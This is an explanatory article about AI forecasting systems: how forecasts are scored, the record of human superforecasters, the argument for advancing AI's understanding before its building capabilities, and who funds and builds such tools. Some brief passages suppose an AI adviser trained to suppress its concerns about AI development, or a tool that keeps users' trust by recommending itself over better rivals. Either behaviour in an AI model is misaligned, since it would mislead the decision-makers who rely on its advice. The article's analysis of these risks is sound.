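# AI forecasting and decision support: building the skill on purpose, and who benefits

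## What is an AI forecaster, and how is a forecast scored?

An AI forecaster is a computer system that takes a question about a future event, collects evidence on it and gives back a probability. Most current ones run on a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, with extra software (a "scaffold") that guides the model through its research. Start-ups sell these systems, forecasting websites hold tournaments where they compete with people, and some philanthropic funders pay for work on them, hoping to help officials and executives make fewer bad decisions. Judging how good they are requires knowing what a probability means and how to score it once the outcome is known.

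### A forecast about the common cold

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried an AI forecaster from FutureSearch, which had offered him a trial. He wanted to know the chances of a project that some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. As he describes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a forecasting system needs a precise question, so he asked how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. After two minutes, the system had launched three subagents (separate runs of the model, each researching a different part) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

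The written explanation described several conditions that would all have to hold. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work against them have failed. The project's own roadmap puts products at least five to seven years away, which leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use. People may not bother to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness, and refitting buildings to clean their air is expensive. The United States also does not routinely count colds, so it might be impossible to show that the rate had halved even if it had. The probability falls quickly when several conditions must all hold. If there were four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%.

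A forecast applies to a question as worded and to the procedure that will settle the answer. The 7% is therefore not exactly the chance that Americans will have half as many colds, because some of the remaining 93% reflects doubt about how colds will be counted rather than doubt about medicine.

Alexander then put the question to Preseen, a rival system, which gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, one of a small group with the best records in forecasting tournaments, gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. The agreement is mildly reassuring but weak evidence, since all three could have relied on the same public material and missed the same thing. The outcome in 2040 would not settle much either, because an event with a true probability of 7% still happens about one time in fourteen. The 7% is a claim about a whole class of forecasts. Of all the events to which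 a good forecaster gives 7%, about seven in a hundred should occur.

### Judgment, statistics and decisions

The cold question calls for *judgmental* forecasting, which means putting probabilities on events that a statistical model alone can't predict. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, contrasts it in a *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting projects with forecasting in meteorology, supply chains and financial trading, which usually relies mainly on large sets of structured data. For example, actuaries can estimate the risk of dying in a flood by counting past deaths. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts that risk at 1 in 8 million a year for an American, and notes that no comparable count exists for a war with North Korea. Some philosophers and economists, including John Stuart Mill and Keynes, doubted that one-off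 events have probabilities at all. The usual reply is that every event is one-off under some description, and that choosing which events to compare it with is itself a judgment. In practice the two kinds of forecasting overlap. FutureSearch's system used a historical record of failed vaccines, and the judgment lay in deciding how far that record applied to a new project.

Forecasters insist on numbers because verbal estimates are easily misunderstood. Mellers and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy that it had a "fair chance". He apparently took this to mean a higher probability.

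Advice requires more than a probability. *Strategic analysis* means working out what the parties to a situation want, what they can do and how each would respond to the others. It often produces a set of scenarios with no number attached. *Decision support* is broader and includes help with framing the options, finding evidence, forecasting consequences and weighing the choices, while a person still decides. A donor deciding whether to back the campaign against colds would need more than the 7% forecast: the chance of success with and without the money, the value of partial success, and some idea of what else the money could buy. FutureSearch's system moved towards decision support when it offered to rank nasal sprays, vaccines and air cleaning by their likely effect. Coefficient Giving makes a similar complaint about much ordinary forecasting. It argues that most people have no reason to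 act differently if a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, whereas an estimate of emissions under a particular carbon tax could change a vote on that tax.

Forecasting is the only one of these three activities with an accepted scoring method, so evidence of skill at forecasting should not be treated as evidence of skill at the other two.

Language models may well get better at all of this as they improve in general. Deliberately *cultivating* the skill means funding work on it, training systems for it and testing them on it, rather than waiting for it to appear. In its request, which closed in February 2026, Coefficient Giving took the AI companies' general progress as given and sought additions that the companies might not supply by default.

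### Calibration is not enough

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Calibration is a natural requirement, but it isn't sufficient on its own.

Suppose three people forecast the same 100 questions, of which 30 will turn out "yes". Anna answers 30% to every question. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are of little use because they don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. Ben answers 10% to sixty of the questions, six of which turn out "yes", and 60% to the other forty, 24 of which turn out "yes". He is also calibrated, and his forecasts do separate the likely from the unlikely. They are *sharper* than Anna's, meaning that his probabilities are on average closer to 0% or 100%. Sharp forecasts are misleading if they aren't calibrated. Carla answers 100% to thirty questions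 and 0% to seventy, and fifteen in each group turn out "yes". She is the sharpest of the three, but anyone who acted on her forecasts would be wrong thirty times.

Calibration seems to depend a good deal on practice with quick feedback. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites weather forecasters as a well-calibrated profession, in contrast to the overconfidence common elsewhere.

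### The Brier score

The standard way to put calibration and sharpness into one number is the Brier score. If *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 on an event that happens scores 0.04; had the event not happened, it would have scored 0.64. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 the mark of having contributed nothing. In the example above Ben averages 0.15, Anna 0.21 and Carla 0.30.

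The attraction of the Brier score is that it gives a forecaster no reason to lie. Suppose the true probability of the event is *q*. The expected score from stating *p* is then

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²
= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on *p*, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when *p* = *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.9 to sound decisive adds 0.04 to their expected score.

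A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*, and many rules that look sensible lack it. Metaculus, the forecasting website that runs the best-known contests between people and AI systems, gives an example in its *Scores FAQ*, a rule under which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a dishonest forecast of 5% does better, with an average of 0.80.

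Skill cannot remove the leftover term *q*(1 − *q*) from the score. The term runs from 0 for a certainty to 0.25 for an even chance, so a Brier score of 0.10 may be poor on easy questions and excellent on hard ones. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about claims that a system gets "85% of questions right", which mean nothing unless one knows how hard the questions were. Forecasters can be compared fairly only if they answered the same questions, ideally at the same time.

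Comparing Brier scores also requires using the same formula. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", so its scores are twice those used here. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* uses the doubled scale, on which someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32 instead of 0.16. Mellers and colleagues state the doubled formula but mistakenly give the undoubled score, 0.16, for a 60% forecast that came true.

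Forecasters can be fairly good at telling which events are more likely and still get a poor Brier score. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared lead scientists' predictions about their own trials with the results. On whether a trial would achieve its main aim, the scientists were fairly good at *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. A randomly chosen successful trial had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 77% of the time. But the scientists were too optimistic, with an average forecast of 59.6% against a success rate of 43.3%. Their Brier score was 0.25, the same as they would have got by forecasting 50% for every trial. Their forecasts of whether trials would close on schedule scored worse, at 0.52.

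### The peer score

Metaculus builds its scores on a different proper rule, the *log score*, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecast that gave the outcome 100% scores 0, and any lower probability scores below 0. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats extreme confidence. Going from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not, while the Brier penalty for the same mistake grows by less than 0.02. Metaculus prefers the log score because it cares about rare events with large consequences, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand matters a great deal.

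The *peer score* then compares each forecaster with the others on the same question. It is 100 times the difference between the forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else:

peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − average of ln *p* over the other forecasters),

where *p* is the probability each gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better. Suppose three people forecast one event.

| Forecaster | Probability of "yes" | Peer score if "yes" | Peer score if "no" |
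|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | +49.0 | −89.6 |
| Ben | 60% | +5.9 | +14.4 |
| Carla | 40% | −54.9 | +75.2 |

Anna's first figure is 49.0 because ln 0.8 is −0.223, the average of ln 0.6 and ln 0.4 is −0.714, and the difference of 0.490 is multiplied by 100. Each column adds up to zero because every gain over another forecaster is that forecaster's loss. Anna cannot influence what the others say, so her best policy is to state what she believes, as it is under the plain log score.

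Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open, counting any period before their first forecast as zero. A good forecast therefore scores more if it is made early. A "spot" peer score uses only the forecast in place at one set time.

Comparing forecasters on the same question largely removes the problem of difficulty, but it makes each score depend on who else is forecasting. The same forecasts earn a high peer score in a weak field and a negative one in a strong field, so peer scores from tournaments with different entrants can't be compared directly.

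### Superforecasters

People measure AI forecasters against a human standard set in a series of tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a university team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. It collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. Volunteers needed a degree and took tests of reasoning and political knowledge. They included a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together.

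The 2% cutoff is arbitrary, and among thousands of entrants some will do well by luck. Lucky forecasters should fall back towards the average the next year. Mellers and her co-workers reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that the superforecasters as a group did not, two years running. Individually, roughly 70% kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts, which draws on Tetlock's book.

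*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that training modules on comparison classes and common biases made forecasters 6 to 11% more accurate each year than untrained ones. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), from Alexander's earlier blog, contrasts poor forecasters, who go with a gut feeling, with superforecasters, who break the problem into pieces, much as FutureSearch's system did with the cold. The 2015 paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", and the attempt to cultivate the skill in machines starts from the same idea. Superforecasters' answers were also meaningfully precise, since their accuracy fell significantly when researchers rounded those answers to the nearest 10%.

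In the best-known result of the 2015 study, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, according to a September 2026 summary in the Hindustan Times. AI Impacts found different figures in other accounts, with 300 days against 100 in Tetlock's book and 400 against about 80 in a later talk. *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), a white paper from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, makes a stronger claim that its superforecasters had lower average error at every point up to 300 days out than users of its public website had at 30 days. The company has an interest in the result, but all the accounts agree that superforecasters can predict further ahead than other forecasters with at least the same accuracy.

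None of them comes close to 2040. Most of the tournament questions ran for months or about a year, and in Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance for predictions five years ahead.

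## Why try to make AI good at forecasting before other things?

Many of the people who want AI to forecast well soon are worried about AI itself. They expect governments and AI companies to have to decide, under time pressure and without precedents, what to do about systems that could do almost all human work. Lukas Finnveden makes the case for building this skill early in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI. Forethought uses "epistemics" to mean how people and institutions work out what is true.

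1. Many of the worst outcomes of advanced AI would be unforced errors by people who do not want them.
2. People with more accurate beliefs would avoid some of these errors.
3. AI will do more and more of the work by which people form beliefs.
4. Effort now can change how well AI does that work, and how soon.
5. It is therefore worth advancing AI's ability to understand the world relative to its ability to build new technology.

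Finnveden uses "understanding" to mean forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. "Building" covers coding, AI research, biotechnology and robotics. He fears building because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands. The conclusion also needs an assumption missing from the list, that understanding can advance without also advancing building. Finnveden suspects that the policy is good but says he isn't confident.

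### Ignorance or incentives?

Hardly anyone with power wants AI to seize control or humanity to die out. Finnveden thinks that if either happens, the most likely reason is that the people in charge underestimated the risk. He says his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, calibrated beliefs about it. This is one person's judgment about an unprecedented event, but it shows how much the argument depends on ignorance being the problem.

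Leaders may instead know the risk and take it because they benefit from it. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Qureshi makes a case similar to Finnveden's. Qureshi's examples of bad decisions are the long neglect of climate scientists and the weak response to early warnings about COVID-19. In both cases warnings existed, but the people who needed them didn't act on them.

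An accurate forecast can stop a government from building an AI system whose risk it has underestimated, but it may not if a rival will build the system anyway. Suppose the government values success at 10 and a catastrophe at −100. If it believes the chance of catastrophe is 2%, the expected value of building is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, so it builds. If the true chance is 20%, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and an accurate forecast would stop it. But if a rival country will build the system regardless, exposing both countries to the same 20% risk, holding back has an expected value of −20. Building is still −12, so the government builds even though it knows the danger.

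The forecast still affects whether the two countries would want a treaty under which both hold back. At 2% neither would, but at 20% both would, since zero is better than −12, though neither can trust the other to comply. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Qureshi cites, traces many wars to difficulties in sharing information and in making reliable commitments. Forecasts might ease the first difficulty, but the second requires other tools, such as ways to verify that each side is keeping its promise.

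Incentives also affect decisions partly by shaping what people believe. People like convenient views, and unclear evidence lets them keep those views while still thinking of themselves as honest. Finnveden thinks that people often choose the truth when it is presented clearly enough. If he is right, a clear forecast from a system with a good record would make convenient views somewhat harder to keep. He accepts that countries might race each other even if none of them underestimated the danger, though he is fairly optimistic that they would find a way to stop if all of them put the chance of a takeover at 20% or more. So the objection limits the argument without defeating it. Better forecasts help most when a mistake would hurt the decision-maker, and least when the gains are private and the losses fall on everyone.

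### What machines add

Judgmental forecasting has never caught on widely among professionals. Finnveden guesses that this is because professions change their habits slowly and because forecasting, though useful, doesn't help an outsider enough to outcompete an experienced insider. But AI developers already score their systems numerically, and they can copy a trained system at almost no cost.

Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, adds that language models are much easier to study than people. Researchers can run the same model hundreds of times, change one instruction and compare the results. They can also partly hide the past from a model by restricting its data, but they can't make a human forecaster forget what has happened. Gooen expects cheap forecasts to spread into areas that human forecasters never reached, such as insurance, project budgets and routine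 software operations. He argues that organisations that use them should make fewer foreseeable mistakes and be better at avoiding conflicts that leave everyone worse off.

The blog post *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence* presents the most hopeful version of the idea. It describes AI advisers that would analyse policies for decision-makers, recognise that letting AI improve itself without control would be dangerous, and advise against it. The post also says this might fail, because developers have an incentive to train their systems not to voice concerns about AI development, and because different groups may listen to different advisers.

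Two of Gooen's other claims seem to weaken the case. He finds the area very promising, but he thinks that if non-profit projects in it fail, they will most likely fail by making no difference, since AI companies may do the useful part themselves. He also sees no clear line between forecasting technology and improvements that make language models better at reasoning in general. If that is right, it may not be possible to put understanding first.

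### Why start early?

AI will probably become good at forecasting eventually, so the case for working on it early depends on whether timing or order matters. In an earlier essay, *Project ideas*, Finnveden argues that it is unclear whether AI will be able to analyse problems such as cheap destructive technology before or after it can cause them. Useful products also tend to lag behind the technology they rely on. Qureshi notes that scientists had proven the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived almost a year into the pandemic.

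Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from April 2026, suggests that this lag will shrink once AI does most research and development, because anyone with enough computing power could then build strong tools quickly. But dangerous technologies might arrive just as quickly by then, so getting the tools a few months earlier could mean having them before the dangerous technologies arrive.

Early choices might also have lasting effects, known as *path dependence*. Finnveden argues that a society with poor methods for finding the truth will struggle to recognise better ones, so both poor and good methods can sustain themselves. He also thinks that people will accept a new method more readily before they know whose views it will contradict. Anyone who believes their own views should expect an accurate forecaster to support them. For example, two parties that disagree about whether a treaty on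 AI would work might both vote today to fund an independent forecasting office, each expecting to be proved right. Once the office gives the treaty a 15% chance of success, the party that expected it to work has a reason to want the office closed. The opportunity for early agreement is smaller if the new method resembles an old one whose results already favour one side, because people will guess what the new results will be.

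In a 2026 essay, Forethought sorts AI's possible effects on people's grasp of the truth into the good, the bad and the ugly. The good includes cheap forecasting of superforecaster quality and knowledge that spreads beyond specialist communities. The bad is unintended harm, as when the world becomes faster and more complex, plausible but wrong text accumulates, and people who rely on AI lose the habit of thinking critically. The ugly is deliberate harm, including tailored propaganda, attacks on institutions that help people understand events, and surveillance that makes people afraid to think aloud.

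Forethought expects the early direction to compound, because people with good tools are better at choosing their next tools, but it doesn't predict which direction will win. Its good historical example is the Scientific Revolution, and its bad one is cults that separate members from doubting relatives. AI adds feedback loops, since models train on text that earlier models wrote and early products shape what users expect. The forces that used to pull societies back from a bad direction may also weaken. Spreading falsehoods widely used to require many willing helpers, and people gradually learned to distrust new kinds of deception. AI could replace the helpers and change the methods faster than people can adapt.

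All this makes it plausible that the outcome could vary a lot, but it is not evidence that a forecasting project could change it. Finnveden calls the arguments for path dependence less solid than those for importance. He can imagine AI companies working hard on forecasting and strategic analysis, or neglecting both for technical research. He admits that this may only reflect his ignorance. For the same reason, he favours projects that richer companies and greater computing power won't soon overtake.

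Starting early can backfire too. Forethought worries that a mediocre tool could win people's trust first and then keep it by recommending itself over its rivals. Forecasting seems less prone to this than most advice, because users can check a forecaster's track record. But that record also makes it harder for a good tool to keep an early lead, since a better one can overtake it once enough questions have resolved.

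### Can understanding advance without building?

Finnveden gives four reasons to think that understanding and building call for different methods, and allows exceptions to each. Builders usually get quicker and clearer feedback on whether something works. They can more often use precise mathematical models. Technology is more modular, so a specialist can work on one part, whereas understanding events means combining messy evidence from many fields. Building is also less political.

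Forecasting whether an AI experiment will work is a hard case for all four. It is forecasting, but it also serves AI research, because researchers and AI agents can think of far more experiments than they can run. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models of the time did no better than guessing when asked which of two research ideas would work better, while a purpose-built system was right 63.6% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training much smaller models to make the same kind of choice.

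General models now do better on a related task. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 changes that AI models had proposed to machine-learning programs, such as one that identifies dog breeds, and measured the effect of each. They then showed five models the program, its score and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. The best of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, but it tended to underestimate large effects. Its R², the share of the variation in its predictions that the actual results explain, was 0.49. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea that a forecaster ranks highest gives a fraction √R² of the gain from choosing the best idea, or about 70% here.

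In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such predictions to decide which experiments to run. In one test, an automated research process could choose 24 experiments on a small language model, and better forecasting led it to larger improvements. When the forecaster had records of earlier experiments on the same model, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger on average than without any records. With records from other models, it was 11.6% larger.

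This kind of forecasting falls on the building side of Finnveden's point about feedback, because an experiment ends in a score. But a question about next week's news also has an answer soon, and Forethought itself names forecasting as an area where developers can measure accuracy fairly easily. Short-range forecasting is more like coding than philosophy in this respect. The contrast holds for long-range strategy, where the right answer may take decades to appear, or never do so.

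Wei Dai raises a further difficulty in the comments on *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence*. Current AI systems need far more data than people do to learn a skill, so they do best at games, mathematics and coding and lag in philosophy and long-range strategy. Making them good at philosophy and strategy might require systems that learn from much less data, which would increase their capabilities everywhere. The replies suggest collecting expert feedback on difficult judgments, or improving the scaffold rather than the model. Finnveden prefers methods that draw out and check what models already know. These approaches would avoid the problem if they work, but understanding may be hardest to improve separately in the subjects where it is most distinct from building.

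Even in AI research, precise models matter less than one might expect, and builders need contextual judgment too. Wang and colleagues gave two standard statistical methods the same records as the language model, which predicted results more accurately than either method in all five settings where it had records of the same system. One of the statistical methods, which looked for similar past experiments, predicted that a variant of a training algorithm would improve a system that already used the algorithm, but the variant made the system worse. The language model had predicted this result almost exactly without any records, presumably because it took account of what the system already contained.

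A better argument for the distinction is that forecasting skill may be modular. In Bansal and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 on dog breeds, so the skill is uneven even within machine learning. Wang and colleagues found that relevant records helped much more than extra reasoning. They scored how well the model ranked experiments, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the right order. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the score from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort improved it to 0.89. If much of the skill consists of specific knowledge, learning to forecast treaties needn't do much for forecasting AI experiments, though neither study tested this directly.

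Unlike a test score, an election forecast is political. AI research and strategy are harder to separate on that basis, because a company that asks its own system whether its next product will be safe has a stake in the answer. Together, the four reasons support a difference of degree, and where a project falls depends more on the questions it tackles than on whether it counts as forecasting.

### Does forecasting work speed up AI in general?

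Coefficient Giving raised this worry about its own request for proposals. Grants for forecasting might produce training data useful for other purposes, or benchmarks that encourage developers to make their models more capable. It judged that the net effect was still likely to be positive, because the funding was modest and would go to downstream tasks rather than fundamental improvements in models. It had also chosen the scope to avoid rewarding deceptive capabilities or *agentic* ones, meaning the ability to pursue goals through a series of actions.

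The argument from scale is a good one if we consider only money. Coefficient Giving planned to give $8–10 million, while companies spend billions on general AI. Qureshi says that only a handful of projects are building decision tools of this kind, so the same sum could enlarge that field considerably while adding almost nothing to general AI. But a small grant can produce an idea that large companies copy. Coefficient Giving's request invited proposals for automatically generating forecasting questions to train AI systems, and a method that turned each day's news into useful training data might well interest an AI company. Finnveden similarly recommends against working on how to train models on AI-generated text in general, because it would be very useful for AI capabilities.

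Restricting the scope works better for some projects than others. Tools that explain a forecast, or break a vague question into precise ones, seem unlikely to make AI much more dangerous. Improvements in accuracy are harder to contain. Qureshi warns that great forecasting systems might also be better at planning, and planning does require predicting what each possible action would lead to. A funder that refuses to pay for agents still can't stop others from building its forecaster into one.

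Gooen doubts that acceleration would be the net result. For that to happen, better forecasts would have to make AI developers smarter about making AI but not much smarter about making it safe, and fail to help the groups that could restrain them. He thinks much depends on whether developers are much better than others at building such tools into their work. They probably are for forecasts of AI experiments, since they run the experiments and would save computing time immediately. Gooen also suggests that people who improve forecasting should use their own tools to judge whether further progress would do harm, and stop if so. That is a weak safeguard because it relies on people to give up their work in response to a forecast.

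Coefficient Giving's answer is therefore convincing for a small programme of tools for officials and analysts, but less convincing for general methods of training better forecasters. The answer does not apply at all to forecasting the results of AI experiments. AI companies already have the records and the motive to do that work, so a funder who wants understanding to come first has little reason to pay for it.

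## Who funds and builds AI forecasting and reasoning tools?

Philanthropic funders paid for much of the early work on forecasting tools and for the public tests that compare them. In 2026 one of their main programmes closed, just as investors were investing more in companies that sell AI forecasts, mainly to hedge funds.

### Coefficient Giving's call for proposals

Coefficient Giving opened its call for "AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning" in late 2025. It planned to award $8–10 million in total, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. Companies could apply, but they faced a higher bar than non-profits.

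The forecasting branch covered both systems that answer questions directly and tools that support forecasting. A *model builder* would turn a written argument into a small program whose assumptions other people can inspect and change. A *question decomposer* would split a question too vague to score, such as the overall effect of a new law, into measurable parts, such as how many firms comply within a year. Other tools would write out the reasons for a forecast, because a good track record alone often doesn't persuade decision-makers.

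The sound reasoning branch was broader. It included *fact tracers*, which follow a claim through its sources back to its origin, and a tool that suggests bets the two sides of a debate could make. It also included tests of the models themselves. One prompts a model to justify an answer, then changes the factor the model cited. If a model cites an upcoming election as the reason a treaty will fail, removing the election from the question should raise its estimate of the treaty's chances. If the estimate stays the same, the election probably wasn't the real reason for the forecast.

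Coefficient Giving expected AI companies to fix obvious failures, such as invented court cases, because customers mind them. It was more worried about subtle errors that don't hurt sales. Users like mild flattery, for example, so companies may have a commercial reason to leave some in. But the funder was less sure of its plans for this branch and expected to make more grants for forecasting.

Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February the funder announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer proposals than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, about two years after *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced the programme under the organisation's former name. Neither closure notice gives a reason or lists the funded projects.

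Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. In March, CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, posted a rolling call for fellowships, courses and conferences that still covered forecasting and AI for epistemics. Longterm Wiki, an online database, lists the funder's support for ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, as running to mid-2027. But Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, told readers of his forecasting newsletter that a grant connected with it would not be renewed. Forecasting projects probably now have to compete with other work on AI risk instead of with each other.

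### Did forecasting grants change decisions?

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* estimates that funders in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Its author was for about a year the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. For comparison, the post credits a malaria charity with saving about 200,000 lives and animal campaigners with getting hundreds of millions of hens out of cages. The author knows of no similar case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision.

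The author also objects that funders started with a tool and then looked for problems it might solve. Most of the money went to platforms, software and research, and little to teams answering important questions. The author argues that funders would have paid for more answers if the answers were valuable. The author thinks the funding has continued mainly because forecasting has become part of the movement's culture, whatever its results. The author adds that forecasting is an enjoyable game, so people can spend a lot of time on it and feel useful without achieving much.

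Much of the money went to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Philip Tetlock co-founded and which runs ForecastBench. In a comment replying to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, says its work has informed AI companies' policies on the safeguards their models need as they become more capable, and that FRI has advised senior US national security officials. FRI has also presented its work to the Congressional Budget Office and the British science and technology department. Rosenberg says he can't share most of the details, though FRI shows case studies to its funders.

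Rosenberg does openly describe one case of a forecast affecting a decision. In a tournament on existential risks, forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. According to Rosenberg, this partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and the funder cited the tournament when it did so. But Coefficient Giving already believed in forecasting, so the case is weak evidence about whether forecasts affect the decisions of ministers or company boards.

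Influencing the companies' policies doesn't necessarily improve them either. One commenter told Rosenberg that the 1% chance of human extinction from AI given by superforecasters in the same tournament was absurdly low. Advice from people with such views might have made the policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work in this area had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. Both groups could still be wrong, and he accepts that they have often underestimated AI progress.

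Rosenberg would prefer to compare forecasting research with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also spread thinly over many users. The comparison is fair, and it explains why there is little proof of forecasting research's impact, but it doesn't show that the research has any. He is disappointed by most attempts to measure the impact of think tanks and public data projects too.

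A researcher involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggested a more concrete approach in the same discussion. An evaluator would find out what share of an organisation's spending passes through teams that use forecasts, and then how much the forecasts change that spending. If an agency spends $1 billion a year, uses forecasts for 5% of it, and moves a tenth of that 5% as a result, the forecasts have redirected $5 million. The evaluator would still have to show that the new use of the money was better than the old one. The researcher knew of no randomised trials of this kind of effect, but was working on one.

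Some professional forecasters share part of the critic's view. One who helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, joined the discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* on the website LessWrong. He agreed that the record of forecasts made by averaging many people's quick judgments "isn't great", and he preferred long analyses that give people new ways to think about a problem. But he expected short, precise questions to become more useful as advanced AI gets closer, partly because AI systems could do much of the work.

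Rosenberg makes a similar bet. He thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster, and officials could give the system confidential documents that they can't show to a panel of outsiders. This would help if cost, delay or secrecy has kept decision-makers from using forecasts, but much less if they never wanted the answer. Public evidence doesn't settle which explanation matters more, so past grants for human forecasting are an uncertain guide to what AI forecasting would achieve.

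### Other non-commercial work

FRI is now largely an AI organisation. Rosenberg says most of its funding has gone to forecasts about AI and to automating forecasting research, and he expects benchmarks and tools for AI forecasters to take up much more of its work. One commenter concluded that the institute should have to compete for funding with other AI safety work, and Rosenberg broadly accepted the comparison.

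Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose. It received $5.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2022 to develop its platform, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2026). In February 2026 Metaculus launched FutureEval, which compares AI forecasters with people and offers $175,000 a year in prizes for bots.

These are small sums, but they attract people who don't need investors. A bot by Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. One tournament involves a lot of luck, but the result makes it hard to argue that a lack of money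 limits accuracy on questions a few months ahead.

The Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit, has used a fellowship to support people building AI tools for human reasoning. Sempere met Gordon Brander there and was impressed by his early scenario-planning tool. The tool asks users about a future they want to explore, then analyzes the forces at work in it.

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) developed Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with uncertain inputs. Coefficient Giving's call named SquiggleAI, which writes Squiggle programs automatically, as an example of a model builder. In June 2026, QURI's founder left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen (2026) explained that he felt short of money for computing and thought advanced AI might arrive soon. QURI now has no full-time staff but has enough money to keep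 its main tools running for at least four years.

Gooen says that raising money was hard even though QURI usually asked for much less than $1 million a year. Most funders in effective altruism now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks. Two that were interested in his field, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, closed fairly quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund, another QURI backer, is also closing, according to *Closing the LTFF spending down funds and a new AI fund*. Gooen had considered turning the tools into a business, but he thought the market was small and that seeking corporate customers would mean doing less for the non-profit researchers he wanted to help.

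### What the companies sell

Preseen sells probabilities on world events that update as news arrives. Its system uses government purchasing records, satellite images, and more unusual signals such as diplomatic flights and enrolments at international schools. Co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts because they move fast when they think they can make money. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) describes Preseen's pilots with some of the world's largest hedge funds and a financial data company. Agarwal's firm led Preseen's first large investment round.

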